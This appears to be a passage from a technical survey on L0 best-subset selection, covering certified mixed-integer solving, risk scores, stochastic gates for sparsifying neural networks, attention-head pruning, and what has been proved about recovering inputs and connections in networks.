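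Guo and colleagues have a stronger result for a two-stage version. In the first stage, each round adds the variables most correlated with the current residuals, refits the model, drops the variables with the smallest coefficients and refits again. If the method can keep at least $4\kappa^2s$ variables, its error eventually gets as close as desired to that of the best $s$-variable subset, or falls below it. Here $\kappa$ is 1 for uncorrelated columns of equal length and rises as columns become closer to reproducing one another. With ten true variables and $\kappa=10$, the method would have to keep 4,000. The second stage is an exact search among the kept variables, which recovers the true set with high probability if the analyst knows $s$ and the identifiability margin is large enough for subsets of the larger size.

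Hazimeh and Mazumder (2019), in *Fast Best Subset Selection*, use coordinate descent for the penalised problem. Their algorithm finds the best coefficient for each variable in turn, holding the others fixed. With columns of unit length and no other penalty, it keeps a coefficient only if its absolute value is at least $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. They prove that the algorithm converges to a point that no change to a single coefficient can improve. Iterative hard thresholding can stop at any such point, but it can also stop at some poor solutions that coordinate descent rules out.

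Coordinate descent can still get stuck at the wrong answer. In the earlier example, two true variables are uncorrelated and a false one has correlation 0.7 with both. If all three columns have unit length, there is no noise, and $\lambda=0.01$, a model with only the false variable has an objective of 0.03 (0.02 error plus 0.01 penalty). The true pair has no error and an objective of 0.02. But coordinate descent stops if it reaches the model with only the false variable, because adding either true variable reduces the error by less than it increases the penalty, and replacing the false variable with one true variable leaves half the signal unexplained.

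Hazimeh and Mazumder therefore add local swaps, which remove a few variables and add a few others at the same time. Swapping one for one doesn't help in the example, but removing the false variable and adding both true ones does. They prove that no swap up to the chosen size can improve the final solution. If the size is large enough to cover every possible change, the solution is the global optimum, but the search is then as hard as the original problem. One-for-one swaps work with up to a million candidates and often give results similar to those of exact solvers.

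### When a small gap settles the selection

Guo and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the true subset is very likely to be the only subset of its size whose squared error is within $n\eta\tau_*$ of the minimum, where $\tau_*$ is the margin and $\eta$ a chosen fraction. When it is, a solver that stops with its bounds less than $n\eta\tau_*$ apart has found the true subset.

Solvers report the gap as a fraction of the error, and the squared error of the true subset is about $n\sigma^2$. Dividing by this, the gap has to be below roughly

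$$\eta\,\frac{\tau_*}{\sigma^2}.$$

With $\eta=\tfrac12$, the largest allowed gap is about 9 percent when a rival has correlation 0.9 with the true variable, as in the earlier example. At a correlation of 0.99 it is 1 percent, the gap at which Lucas and colleagues stop their solver. For Breiman's three near-tied equations it would be about 0.1 percent. Choosing $\eta=\tfrac12$ also quadruples the data that the theorem requires, to more than 100,000 observations in Breiman's case. When models are that close, too little data would probably become a problem before the solver did.

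The analyst doesn't know the margin, so a small gap can't show on its own that the selection is right. But the analyst can test whether the selection is unique on the data at hand by solving again with a constraint that at least one of the selected variables must be left out. The new lower bound applies to every other subset of the permitted size. If it is 5 percent above the error of the original selection, every other subset has an error at least 5 percent higher. A new sample could still give a different best subset.

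### Risk scores

Medicine has some of the clearest examples of sparse models that people use directly. Liu and colleagues list Ustun and Rudin's medical scoring systems among the applications of mixed-integer programming. Ustun and Rudin's RiskSLIM method fits a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with an L0 penalty and requires every coefficient to be a small whole number. This produces a short list of points that a clinician can add up by hand, and the solver reports how far the score could be from the best one under the same restrictions.

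One RiskSLIM score, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have seizures, using recordings of brain activity and the patient's history. It has six items. One is worth two points and the others one each. The estimated risk is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-\text{score}}},$$

which is about 5 percent for a score of 0, 12 percent for 1 and 50 percent for 3.

An auditor can check nearly everything about a model like this. The items have clinical definitions, so two people can score the same patient and compare results. Anyone can recalculate the risk, and a hospital can test whether about half of its patients with a score of 3 go on to have seizures. With the training data, the auditor can also rerun the solver and confirm the gap. The score is the whole model, so there is no larger system it could be unfaithful to.

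The certificate covers only the fit to the training data, under the chosen restrictions. It doesn't show that the patients were typical or that the items cause seizures, and another score might do almost as well. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* adds that best-subset selection doesn't automatically account for the uncertainty from choosing the variables and fitting them on the same data.

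### Two kinds of non-convexity

In linear regression, the L0 problem is non-convex only because of the choice of variables. Once the variables are chosen, the remaining problem is ordinary least squares, perhaps with a ridge penalty and limits on the coefficients. That problem is convex, and so is the relaxed problem used to compute the lower bounds.

A neural network has a second kind of non-convexity, which remains even after the weights to keep have been chosen. If a network multiplies its input $x$ by two weights in turn, giving $w_2w_1x$, and the correct output is $x$, then the squared error at $x=1$ is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. This error is 0 when both weights are 1 or both are $-1$, but it is 1 halfway between, where both weights are 0. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The choice of support doesn't cause this, since both weights are free to take any value.

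Branch and bound fails for neural networks because the problem remains non-convex even when researchers replace the yes-or-no choice for each weight with a gate that takes fractional values. Training this relaxed version gives only an upper bound on its minimum loss, but a certificate needs a lower bound. Zero is always a lower bound, because the usual losses can't be negative, but it is nearly useless. If a sparse network has a loss of 2, a lower bound of zero leaves a proven gap of 100 percent. Nobody has a useful lower bound for networks of practical size, so a circuit from a sparse language model fails the certificate check however good it is in other respects.

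The fast methods have counterparts in networks. Gao and colleagues use a form of iterative hard thresholding when they keep only the largest weights after each training step. But Bertsimas and colleagues' convergence proof assumes a convex loss, and Guo and colleagues' selection result assumes a linear model as well.

Exact training is possible in principle for very small networks. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, whose neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which observations switch each neuron on and whether its output weight is positive or negative, the squared-error fit becomes a convex problem. A solver could solve this problem for every combination and every choice of which weights to keep, then certify the best solution. A neuron with two inputs and no constant term can divide 100 observations in at most 200 ways, so three such neurons allow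 up to 8 million combinations, or 64 million including the signs of their output weights. With ten inputs and 1,000 observations, a single neuron allows about $5\times10^{21}$ divisions.

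## Gates that make the L0 count trainable

Researchers train large networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work for the L0 count, which changes only when a weight reaches exactly zero. Reducing a weight from 0.5 to 0.001, for example, leaves the count unchanged. The count's slope is zero wherever the weight isn't zero, so adding an L0 penalty to the loss would have no effect on the training steps.

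Louizos and colleagues make the count trainable by letting chance decide which weights the network uses on each pass. They write each weight as $\theta_j=\tilde\theta_j z_j$, where $\tilde\theta_j$ is an ordinary trainable number and $z_j$ is a gate. In the simplest version, the gate is 1 with probability $\pi_j$ and 0 otherwise. The expected number of nonzero weights is then the sum of the $\pi_j$, which changes smoothly, and the objective becomes

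$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\text{loss}(\tilde\theta\odot z)\big]+\lambda\sum_j\pi_j,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own gate.

Averaging over the gates doesn't change the lowest achievable value of the objective. Each draw of the gates gives one sparse network, and the average objective over these networks can't be lower than that of the best one. The two are equal when every gate's probability is set to the 0 or 1 that selects the best network. *Probabilistic Best Subset Selection via Gradient-Based Optimization* (Yin, Ho and colleagues, 2022) proves an equivalence of this kind for linear regression.

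But gradient descent also needs the slope of the loss term. An on/off draw doesn't provide one, because raising $\pi_j$ from 0.60 to 0.61 usually leaves the drawn gate unchanged. The hard concrete gate avoids this problem by allowing values between off and on.

### One hard concrete gate, step by step

Each gate has one trainable parameter, $\log\alpha$. On every training pass, the computer sets the gate in three steps:

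1. Noise: draw $u$ at random between 0 and 1 and compute $s=\sigma\big((\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha)/\beta\big)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The result is strictly between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, known as the temperature, controls how strongly the values cluster near the two ends.
2. Stretch: compute $\bar s=s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma$, which extends the range to run from $\gamma$, just below 0, to $\zeta$, just above 1.
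3. Clip: set the gate to 0 if $\bar s$ is negative, to 1 if it is above 1, and to $\bar s$ otherwise.

Louizos and colleagues use $\beta=2/3$, $\gamma=-0.1$ and $\zeta=1.1$. When $\log\alpha=0$, a draw of $u=0.7$ gives $s=0.78$ and $\bar s=0.84$, so the gate is 0.84. A draw of $u=0.9$ gives $\bar s=1.06$, which is clipped to 1, and a draw of $u=0.1$ gives $\bar s=-0.06$, which is clipped to 0. Since $u$ doesn't depend on $\log\alpha$, the computer can hold $u$ fixed and calculate the missing slope, which is the rate at which the gate changes with $\log\alpha$.

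The penalty needs the probability that the gate is not zero. This happens when $s$ is above $-\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$, which is 1/12 here, or equivalently when $\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha$ is above $\beta\log(-\gamma/\zeta)$. The noise term $\log u-\log(1-u)$ follows a logistic distribution, so the probability has a simple formula:

$$P(z\neq0)=\sigma\!\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)=\sigma(\log\alpha+1.60).$$

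The sum of these probabilities over all gates replaces the L0 count. After training, Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and fix each gate at

$$\hat z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\ \sigma(\log\alpha)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big).$$

The training-time probability and the test-time value can differ a good deal:

| $\log\alpha$ | Chance of being open in training (its count in the penalty) | Chance of a value strictly between 0 and 1 | Test-time value |
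|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| −2.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0 |
| −1.60 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 2.40 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1 |

At $\log\alpha=0$, a gate counts as 0.83 of a parameter in the penalty and multiplies its weight by 0.5 at test time. The test-time gate reaches 0 when $\log\alpha$ falls to about $-2.4$, where the gate is still open in about 31 percent of training passes. If every gate were at $-2.2$, the penalty would count 35 percent of the network's weights as nonzero, but the gates would not set any weights to zero at test time.

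Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, note that this test-time value is neither the mean nor the median of the random gate. They use the median, which reaches 0 at $\log\alpha=-1.6$, so when $\log\alpha$ is between $-2.4$ and $-1.6$, their rule removes a connection that the original rule keeps. The choice made little difference in their early experiments, and in their successful runs most gates ended at 0 or 1.

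### Hard steps with a surrogate gradient

The main alternative is a gate that is 1 if its parameter is positive and 0 otherwise. Because this step has zero slope, training uses a substitute slope to compute the gradient. The straight-through estimator uses a slope of 1, as if the gate were equal to its parameter. The network has the same on-or-off gates in training and at test time, but the gradient is biased.

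Suppose the correct output is 1, and the gate gives 0 when closed ($z=0$) and 3 when open ($z=1$), so the squared error is $(1-3z)^2$. The error is 1 with the gate closed and 4 with it open, so the gate should stay closed. But the slope at $z=0$ is $-6$, which pushes the gate's parameter up until the gate opens, where the slope is 12 and pushes the parameter down again. The gate keeps switching unless the weight shrinks towards 1.

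Gumbel-sigmoid gates use the noise step of the hard concrete gate without the stretch and clip, so they can approach 0 but never reach it. They are named for their noise, which Botteghi and Fasel (2024), in *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization*, derive from the difference between two Gumbel random variables.

### Gradient-based selection in ordinary regression

When gates select badly in a neural network, the cause could be the gates or the network. Yin and colleagues tested gradient-trained gates without a network by using on/off gates to select variables in a linear regression. For each draw of the gates, they fit the selected variables by least squares, which gives the best coefficients for that subset. Their preferred method, U2G, draws two related subsets, compares their objectives and shifts the gate probabilities towards the better one. On average, these shifts follow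 the exact slope.

The table shows precision (the percentage of selected variables that are true) followed by recall (the percentage of true variables selected), averaged over 100 simulated datasets. The datasets have 60 observations each in the first two columns and 100 in the third.

| Method | 3 true of 200, signal-to-noise 21.3 | 3 true of 200, signal-to-noise 2.4 | 10 true of 1,000, signal-to-noise 5 |
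|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 / 100 | 78.0 / 78.0 | – |
| Coordinate descent with swaps | 100 / 100 | 95.3 / 68.0 | 94.5 / 94.0 |
| Gates, U2G gradient | 99.0 / 100 | 97.1 / 85.0 | 89.6 / 98.0 |
| Gates, REINFORCE gradient | 8.9 / 65.7 | 9.2 / 50.3 | – |
| Lasso | 78.0 / 100 | 74.7 / 85.0 | 16.2 / 99.5 |

With a strong signal, the U2G gates almost matched the exact solver. With a weaker signal, they found more of the true variables in this simulation. This doesn't show that they came closer to the minimum, because the subset with the lowest error in 60 noisy observations needn't be the true one, and the two methods selected different numbers of variables (on average, 3 for the solver and 2.65 for the gates).

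The REINFORCE row is more worrying for neural networks. REINFORCE uses the same objective and data as U2G, and its gradient is also correct on average, but individual estimates are much noisier. In the easiest problem, it selected 32 variables, and fewer than one in ten were true. Noisy gradient estimates can therefore ruin the selection even when best-subset selection works perfectly.

Yin and colleagues also prove that their gates converge to the true support, but only for gradients averaged over the gate draws and the data. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed columns, enough observations, a suitable penalty and few open gates at the start. A real run has one dataset and noisy gradients. It also produces no lower bound on the error, so it provides no certificate of optimality.

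*COMBSS* (2022) instead lets each gate take any value from 0 to 1 and adjusts those values by gradient descent. Its code includes examples with about 10,000 candidate variables. *Best Subset Solution Path for Linear Dimension Reduction Models using Continuous Optimization* (2024) extends the approach to a related model and shows that the objective there is concave, so its minima are at the corners of the permitted range, where every gate is 0 or 1. But there may be many such minima, and the starting point can determine which one the method reaches. According to *Robust Best Subset Selection via Fast Approximate MM-Estimation* (2026), a single outlying observation can distort squared-error solutions at every subset size, whether they come from COMBSS or from exact selection.

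### Gates against magnitude pruning

Hard concrete gates performed poorly in the first large comparison in neural networks. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) compared them with magnitude pruning, which gradually removes the smallest weights during training. It covered more than 4,000 training runs, some using other methods, on an English-to-German translation transformer and on ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters.

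On the transformer, gates were among the best methods at low and moderate sparsity. Magnitude pruning was better at high sparsity and trained 1.24 times as fast. In hundreds of runs on ResNet-50, gates either removed no weights and left the network at full accuracy, or made it sparse and reduced its accuracy to about the level of random guessing.

Gale and colleagues pointed out the mismatch between training and testing. A weight that is zero in 10 percent of training passes is nonzero at test time, when its gate would be 0.67 with the usual settings. When they put gates on the individual weights of a Wide ResNet, another image classifier, the network was sparse during training but had no zeros at test time. They acknowledged that other settings might have worked much better.

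Later work by Gallego-Posada and colleagues supported this. They reproduced the failure on a Wide ResNet and traced it largely to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves a parameter. At the original learning rate of 0.1, the gates barely moved from their starting values. At a rate of 6, many gates moved to either 0 or 1, and the network became sparse without losing accuracy.

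With a further correction to weight decay, they trained sparse versions of ResNet-50. The full network misclassified 23.9 percent of images, compared with 27.5 percent when about half the gates were open and 29.7 percent when about 30 percent were open. They also compared gates with magnitude pruning of an already trained network, using the same target in every layer. At 30 percent open, gates had an error of 31.7 percent, against 34.7 percent for pruning followed by 20 more passes through the training data. At targets of 70 and 90 percent, pruning was slightly better.

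These gates removed whole filters, which are groups of weights, whereas Gale and colleagues had removed up to 98 percent of individual weights. The two ResNet-50 experiments therefore aren't directly comparable, though Gallego-Posada and colleagues also report success with individual weights on smaller image tasks. The 2019 failure now looks like a problem of training settings. It still shows how easily a gated network can fail even when a good sparse solution exists.

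### Pruning attention heads

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights for moving information between tokens. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues put one hard concrete gate on each head, so the penalty counted a few dozen heads instead of millions of weights. They took a trained translation model and continued training it with the penalty.

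The part of their English–Russian model that processes the source sentence had 48 heads. Removing 38 of them lowered the model's BLEU score, which rates similarity to human translations from 0 to 100, by only 0.15 points from about 30. On film subtitles, keeping just 4 heads lowered the score by no more than 0.25 points. Almost every gate ended fully open or fully closed, so the test-time mismatch had little effect.

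Before pruning, Voita and colleagues identified heads with recognisable functions. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some to a grammatically related word such as the subject of a verb, and one to the rarest words in the sentence. When 17 heads remained, all these functions were still present. With fewer heads, some functions moved to other heads, and heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. A head's function after pruning is therefore weak evidence of what it did in the original model. Studies that train a mask while leaving the weights fixed avoid this particular problem.

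Voita and colleagues also trained models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones. At the smallest size, the pruned model scored 28.9 and the one trained from scratch scored 28.4. Gale and colleagues likewise couldn't match their pruned networks by training the same sparse pattern from scratch. Knowing which parts of a network survived pruning is therefore not enough to reproduce the model. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because least squares gives the same coefficients for a given set of variables however the analyst found them.

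Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, treated head pruning explicitly as subset selection. They found it hard to reach a chosen number of heads by adjusting the penalty in Voita and colleagues' method, so they let the user set the number. Their method adds noise to each head's score and smoothly approximates picking the highest scores. It gave better accuracy for a given number of heads. A language model with more than 90 percent of its heads removed still scored about 80 percent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

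More recent work qualifies the idea of a fixed set of important heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites a study with learned gates in which a head's effect could depend on the context and on other heads. But in the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), about one head per hidden feature was enough, and the rest could be removed. A small, fixed set of important heads can therefore exist when a task has a known number of separate features, but we have no list of a language model's features.

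### How gated training differs from best-subset selection

The average over random networks has the same minimum as the L0 problem, but a training run can stop elsewhere. While gates are partly random, training favours networks whose error stays low when parts are randomly removed. In linear regression with on/off gates, the average squared error equals the error with each gate fixed at $\pi_j$, plus $\pi_j(1-\pi_j)\tilde\theta_j^2$ for each variable of unit length. This extra term penalises large coefficients, much as ridge regression does, and disappears only when the gate is certain to be open or closed. So the objective is closest to the L0 count when training has pushed each $\pi_j$ close to 0 or 1.

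The size of an open gate doesn't measure importance, because a gate of 0.5 on a weight of 4 has the same effect as a gate of 1 on a weight of 2. Weight decay, a standard penalty on squared weights, makes this problem worse. In Louizos and colleagues' version, the penalty on each weight is multiplied by the chance that its gate is open, so training can lower the penalty by closing gates. In one layer where Gallego-Posada and colleagues wanted 30 percent of gates closed, about 60 percent closed. When they stopped weight decay from affecting the gates, the figure fell to about 30 percent.

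When the clip sets a gate to exactly 0, neither the gate nor its weight gets any gradient from the loss on that pass. At $\log\alpha=-5$, this happens about 97 percent of the time. Louizos and colleagues expected this to cause no trouble, since many ordinary neurons also block gradients on some inputs. But it can make an early mistake hard to reverse. For example, suppose a single weight has an on/off gate, a correct value of 1, a loss of $\tfrac12(1-\tilde\theta z)^2$ and a penalty of $\lambda=0.2$ when the gate is open. The best solution keeps the weight, which makes the loss plus penalty 0.2 instead of 0.5. But if the weight starts at 0.1, opening the gate reduces the loss by only 0.095, which is less than the penalty, so training begins to close it. Whether the weight grows enough before the gate closes depends on their starting values and learning rates. Yin and colleagues avoid this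 problem by refitting the coefficients for every draw of the gates, which takes little compute in linear regression but would mean retraining a neural network each time.

Lowering the temperature $\beta$ from 2/3 to 0.1 makes the gate more like an on/off switch. At $\log\alpha=0$, its contribution to the L0 count in the penalty falls from 0.83 to 0.56, but the share of passes on which it gets a gradient from the loss also falls, from 66 to 12 percent.

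The penalty weight $\lambda$ is harder to set than in regression. On one image task, Gallego-Posada and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of gates stayed open as $\lambda$ increased over several orders of magnitude, then suddenly fewer than 40 percent did. Even on a small network, systematically searching for a penalty that left half the gates open took at least six full training runs. How the penalty is spread across layers also affects what survives. Louizos and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with two ways of spreading it. The resulting networks had errors of 0.9 and 1.0 percent, but one kept 462 of the 500 neurons feeding its last layer and the other kept 25.

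Constrained training replaces the fixed penalty with a ceiling on the expected share of open gates. The training algorithm increases the penalty while the share is above the ceiling and resets it to zero once the share is no longer above it. Gallego-Posada and colleagues consistently came within about a percentage point of their targets this way. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) develops another rule for adjusting the penalty and also tests it with hard concrete gates. As in regression, a ceiling can reach levels of sparsity that no fixed penalty can.

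A ceiling controls how many gates stay open, but not which ones. Starting values also affect the result. Gallego-Posada and colleagues got a more accurate ResNet-50 at the same target when they began with 99 percent of gates open instead of 92 percent. For the digit classifiers, they report similar errors and layer sizes across five runs. To check stability, an auditor would also need to know whether runs with different random seeds keep the same parts.

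## What has been proved about selection inside networks

Networks with different weights can compute the same function, so the function doesn't determine a unique set of internal connections. A theorem about recovering the right connections therefore needs a definition of "right". Most proofs so far concern a network's inputs, which are given by the data, like the variables in a regression. Results for internal connections are fewer and rest on stronger assumptions.

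### Changing the weights without changing the function

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) + 1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1x_2).$$

The incoming weights are 2 and 1, the outgoing weights are also 2 and 1, and the L0 count is 4.

Swapping the two neurons, together with their weights, doesn't change the function or the count, but it turns the connection from $x_1$ to neuron 1 into a connection from $x_1$ to neuron 2. A layer of 1,000 neurons has $1000!$ equivalent orders, a number with 2,568 digits, so anyone comparing the connections of two trained networks has to match up their neurons first.

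Splitting a neuron, by contrast, raises the number of nonzero weights. If we replace the second neuron with two copies, each with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, the function is the same but the network now has six nonzero weights, so an L0 penalty rules the split out. Weight decay doesn't rule out splitting, because if all four weights of the copies are $1/\sqrt2$, their squares add up to 2, the same as for the original neuron.

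Pruning by weight magnitude can give different results on networks that compute the same function. For any positive $c$, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ changes the magnitudes but not the function or the number of nonzero weights. In the original network, a rule that keeps only the largest weight in each layer keeps both weights of the first neuron, leaving $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, the larger part of the function. If the second neuron is first scaled with $c=3$, its incoming weight becomes 3 and its outgoing weight 1/3. The same rule then keeps the second neuron's incoming weight and the first neuron's outgoing weight. No path connects an input to the output, so the pruned network always returns zero.

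In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) observed the same problem in ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million parameters. After they randomly rescaled the trained network's neurons, magnitude pruning kept a different set of weights and accuracy dropped sharply. They proposed scoring each weight by multiplying the weights along every path through it and adding up the absolute values of these products. In the small example, the weights of the first neuron score 4 and those of the second score 1, whatever $c$ is. On the original ResNet-18, both methods gave the same accuracy when they removed the same share of weights, between 10 and 80 percent. The theory behind the path score doesn't yet cover attention layers.

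*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves a similar result for pruning whole neurons. If a rule ranks neurons by how much their activations vary, rescaling can put them in almost any order. Multiplying each neuron's variance by its squared outgoing weights fixes this.

Ordinary training doesn't rescale neurons at random, and weight decay pushes each neuron towards the scale at which its incoming and outgoing weights are about equal in size. Magnitude rules should therefore work better in practice than the small example suggests. But which weights they keep still depends partly on training settings unrelated to the function.

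### Selecting a network's inputs

Each input's weights into the first layer form a column of that layer's weight matrix, and the network ignores the input if its column is all zeros. In the example the columns are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and an unused third input would have the column $(0,0)$. Swapping neurons reorders the entries in each column, splitting a neuron repeats one entry, and scaling a neuron multiplies one entry by a positive number. None of these changes to the weights can make a zero column nonzero or a nonzero column zero, so the set of selected inputs stays the same.

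Yamada and colleagues, in *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), select inputs by multiplying each one by a trainable random gate. They replace the noise of the hard concrete gate with a normal distribution:

$$z_d=\min\big(1,\max(0,\ \mu_d+\epsilon_d)\big),\qquad \epsilon_d\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The gate is open with probability $\Phi(\mu_d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu_d=\sigma=0.5$, for example, an input counts as 0.84 of an input in the penalty. *GRAFT* (2026) uses the same gates to choose variables for survival analysis.

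The theoretical support for these gates is limited. Suppose that each of $k$ inputs carries information about the output that all the others lack, and that the remaining inputs add nothing. Yamada and colleagues prove that finding the most informative $k$ inputs is then equivalent to finding the best probabilities for a set of on/off gates. The result applies to an ideal objective computed from the true distribution of the data, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent on a finite sample will find the right inputs. The first assumption also fails if two inputs are copies of each other.

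The choice of noise also affects stability. Yamada and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 3s from 8s using about six pixels, from 20 random starting points. Hard concrete gates and normal gates had similar accuracy (91.7 and 92.4 percent), but the hard concrete gates selected pixels much less consistently from run to run. Yamada and colleagues attribute this to noisier gradients. They add that it is not a problem for compressing a network, where "the sparsity pattern within the network does not matter", but the pattern does matter for an audit.

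Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a different method finds exactly the relevant inputs, with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate. They had already proved this for one hidden layer of tanh neurons in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020). The more general theorem covers many deep networks, under these assumptions:

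- The activation functions are analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. This includes tanh but excludes ReLU, which has a kink at zero.
- Some setting of the network's weights, all within fixed bounds, produced the data, apart from random noise.
- The network stays the same size as the data grow.
- The inputs have a positive, continuous density over their whole range, so none is an exact function of the others.

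Their method only approximates an L0 penalty. The first round of training penalises the length of each input's column (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The second round divides each column's penalty by a power of its length from the first round. If a relevant input's column had length 1 and an irrelevant one's had length 0.01, a power of 2 would make the irrelevant column's penalty per unit of length 10,000 times as large. With a power of 1, each selected column whose length didn't change between rounds would add exactly 1 to the penalty, so if none changed, the total would be the number of selected inputs.

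The proof relies on what all networks that compute the true function have in common, so it doesn't need to identify each one. In any such network, a relevant input's column must be longer than some fixed minimum, since a zero column would make the network ignore that input. An irrelevant input's column can shrink to zero without affecting the function, so the penalty pushes it there. The theorem doesn't need the lasso's irrepresentable condition, and the network may have more neurons than the one that generated the data. But the theorem gives no usable sample size, and it applies to the exact minimum of a non-convex objective, which training may not reach.

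Dinh and Ho tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 5,000 observations and 50 inputs, 10 of them relevant. The method selected exactly the 10 relevant inputs in 63 runs. The first round alone never did, because it kept irrelevant inputs. The full method's failures came mostly from dropping relevant inputs. The simulation can't separate the effect of too little data from that of imperfect training.

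Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this gap by not training a network to select the inputs. For independent standard normal inputs, they average $y(xx^\top-I)$ over the data, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A result called Stein's formula gives the expected value as

$$W_1^\top H\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the first layer's weight matrix and $H$ is the average curvature of the rest of the network. An irrelevant input has a zero column in $W_1$, and so a row and a column of zeros in this matrix. The method computes the leading eigenvectors and keeps the inputs whose entries exceed a threshold.

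Du and colleagues prove that this calculation, given a suitable threshold, finds exactly the right inputs when the number of observations is of order $p^2$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. An initial screening step reduces the requirement to order $s\log p$ for $s$ relevant inputs. The guarantee applies to the computed result and extends to ReLU networks of any depth. However, the analyst must know or estimate the distribution of the inputs, and every relevant input must have a curved effect. For example, the first diagonal entry of the matrix is 2 if $y=x_1^2$ but 0 if $y=x_1$, so the method would miss a purely linear effect.

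Correlated inputs remain a problem in newer work. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Bayesian Deep Functional Learning with Structured Region Selection*, select regions of a curve, such as the part of a heart recording that predicts the duration of a heartbeat's main spike. They prove that their method recovers the true regions, but the proof assumes that no other set of regions predicts almost equally well. When neighbouring parts of the curve are highly correlated, they suggest treating the selection as a "predictive sparse representative" rather than the unique truth. On the heart recordings, the method selected the whole reference interval around the spike, but more than half of its selection lay outside that interval.

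### Selecting internal connections

*Consistent Sparse Deep Learning* (Sun, Song and Liang, 2021) gives the closest counterpart for connections to the best-subset theorem. It defines the true network as the one in a permitted class that approximates the true function to a given accuracy with the fewest connections, so the target is itself the solution to an L0 problem.

Sun and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior distribution over the weights and uses the data to update it to a posterior. In the prior, each connection is present with a small probability $\lambda$. The weight of a present connection is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and that of an absent one from a much narrower distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. If $\sigma_0$ were zero, the prior would include an L0 penalty of $\log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$ for each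 present connection, or about 11.5 for the value $\lambda=0.00001$ that they use in a simulation.

The theorem requires bounded inputs, activation functions that aren't too steep, and a true network whose number of connections grows more slowly than the number of observations. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of each connection converges to 1 if the true network has it and to 0 otherwise. The true network can be recovered only up to changes such as swapping neurons, rescaling them in a ReLU network, or flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's weights.

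The theorem also needs an identifiability condition, which is much harder to justify. Under this condition, any network whose predictions are close enough to the true network's must have the same connections, apart from swaps, sign changes and rescalings. In regression, the identifiability margin measures how close this kind of condition is to failing, and the theorem there uses the margin to calculate the sample size needed. Sun and colleagues instead assume that the condition holds.

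It can fail even in a tiny network. Suppose two inputs are never negative, as when they come from an earlier ReLU layer, and the network must compute $y_1=x_1+x_2$ and $y_2=x_2$. One solution does the addition in the hidden layer:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\quad y_1=h_1,\quad y_2=h_2.$$

Another does it at the output:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\quad y_1=h_1+h_2,\quad y_2=h_2.$$

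Both networks have five nonzero weights, the fewest with which a network with one hidden layer can perform the task. Swapping or rescaling neurons can't turn one into the other. Neither the L0 penalty nor any amount of data provides a basis for choosing between them, yet an inspector would describe their mechanisms differently.

Sun and colleagues tested their method on simulated data from a tanh network with 1,000 inputs, of which 5 mattered. The network they trained had about 5,000 possible connections, and the true network used 10. The method selected exactly the right inputs in all ten datasets of 10,000 observations each, but it was less accurate with connections. It found all the true ones, but 38 percent of the connections it selected were false, or about six per network. Selecting again after retraining reduced the false share to 15 percent.

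This method selects weights by magnitude. With the settings in the simulation, it keeps every weight whose absolute value is above about 0.0027. Rescaling isn't an issue for tanh neurons, but in a ReLU network, which weights it keeps would depend on the scale resulting from the prior and the training run.

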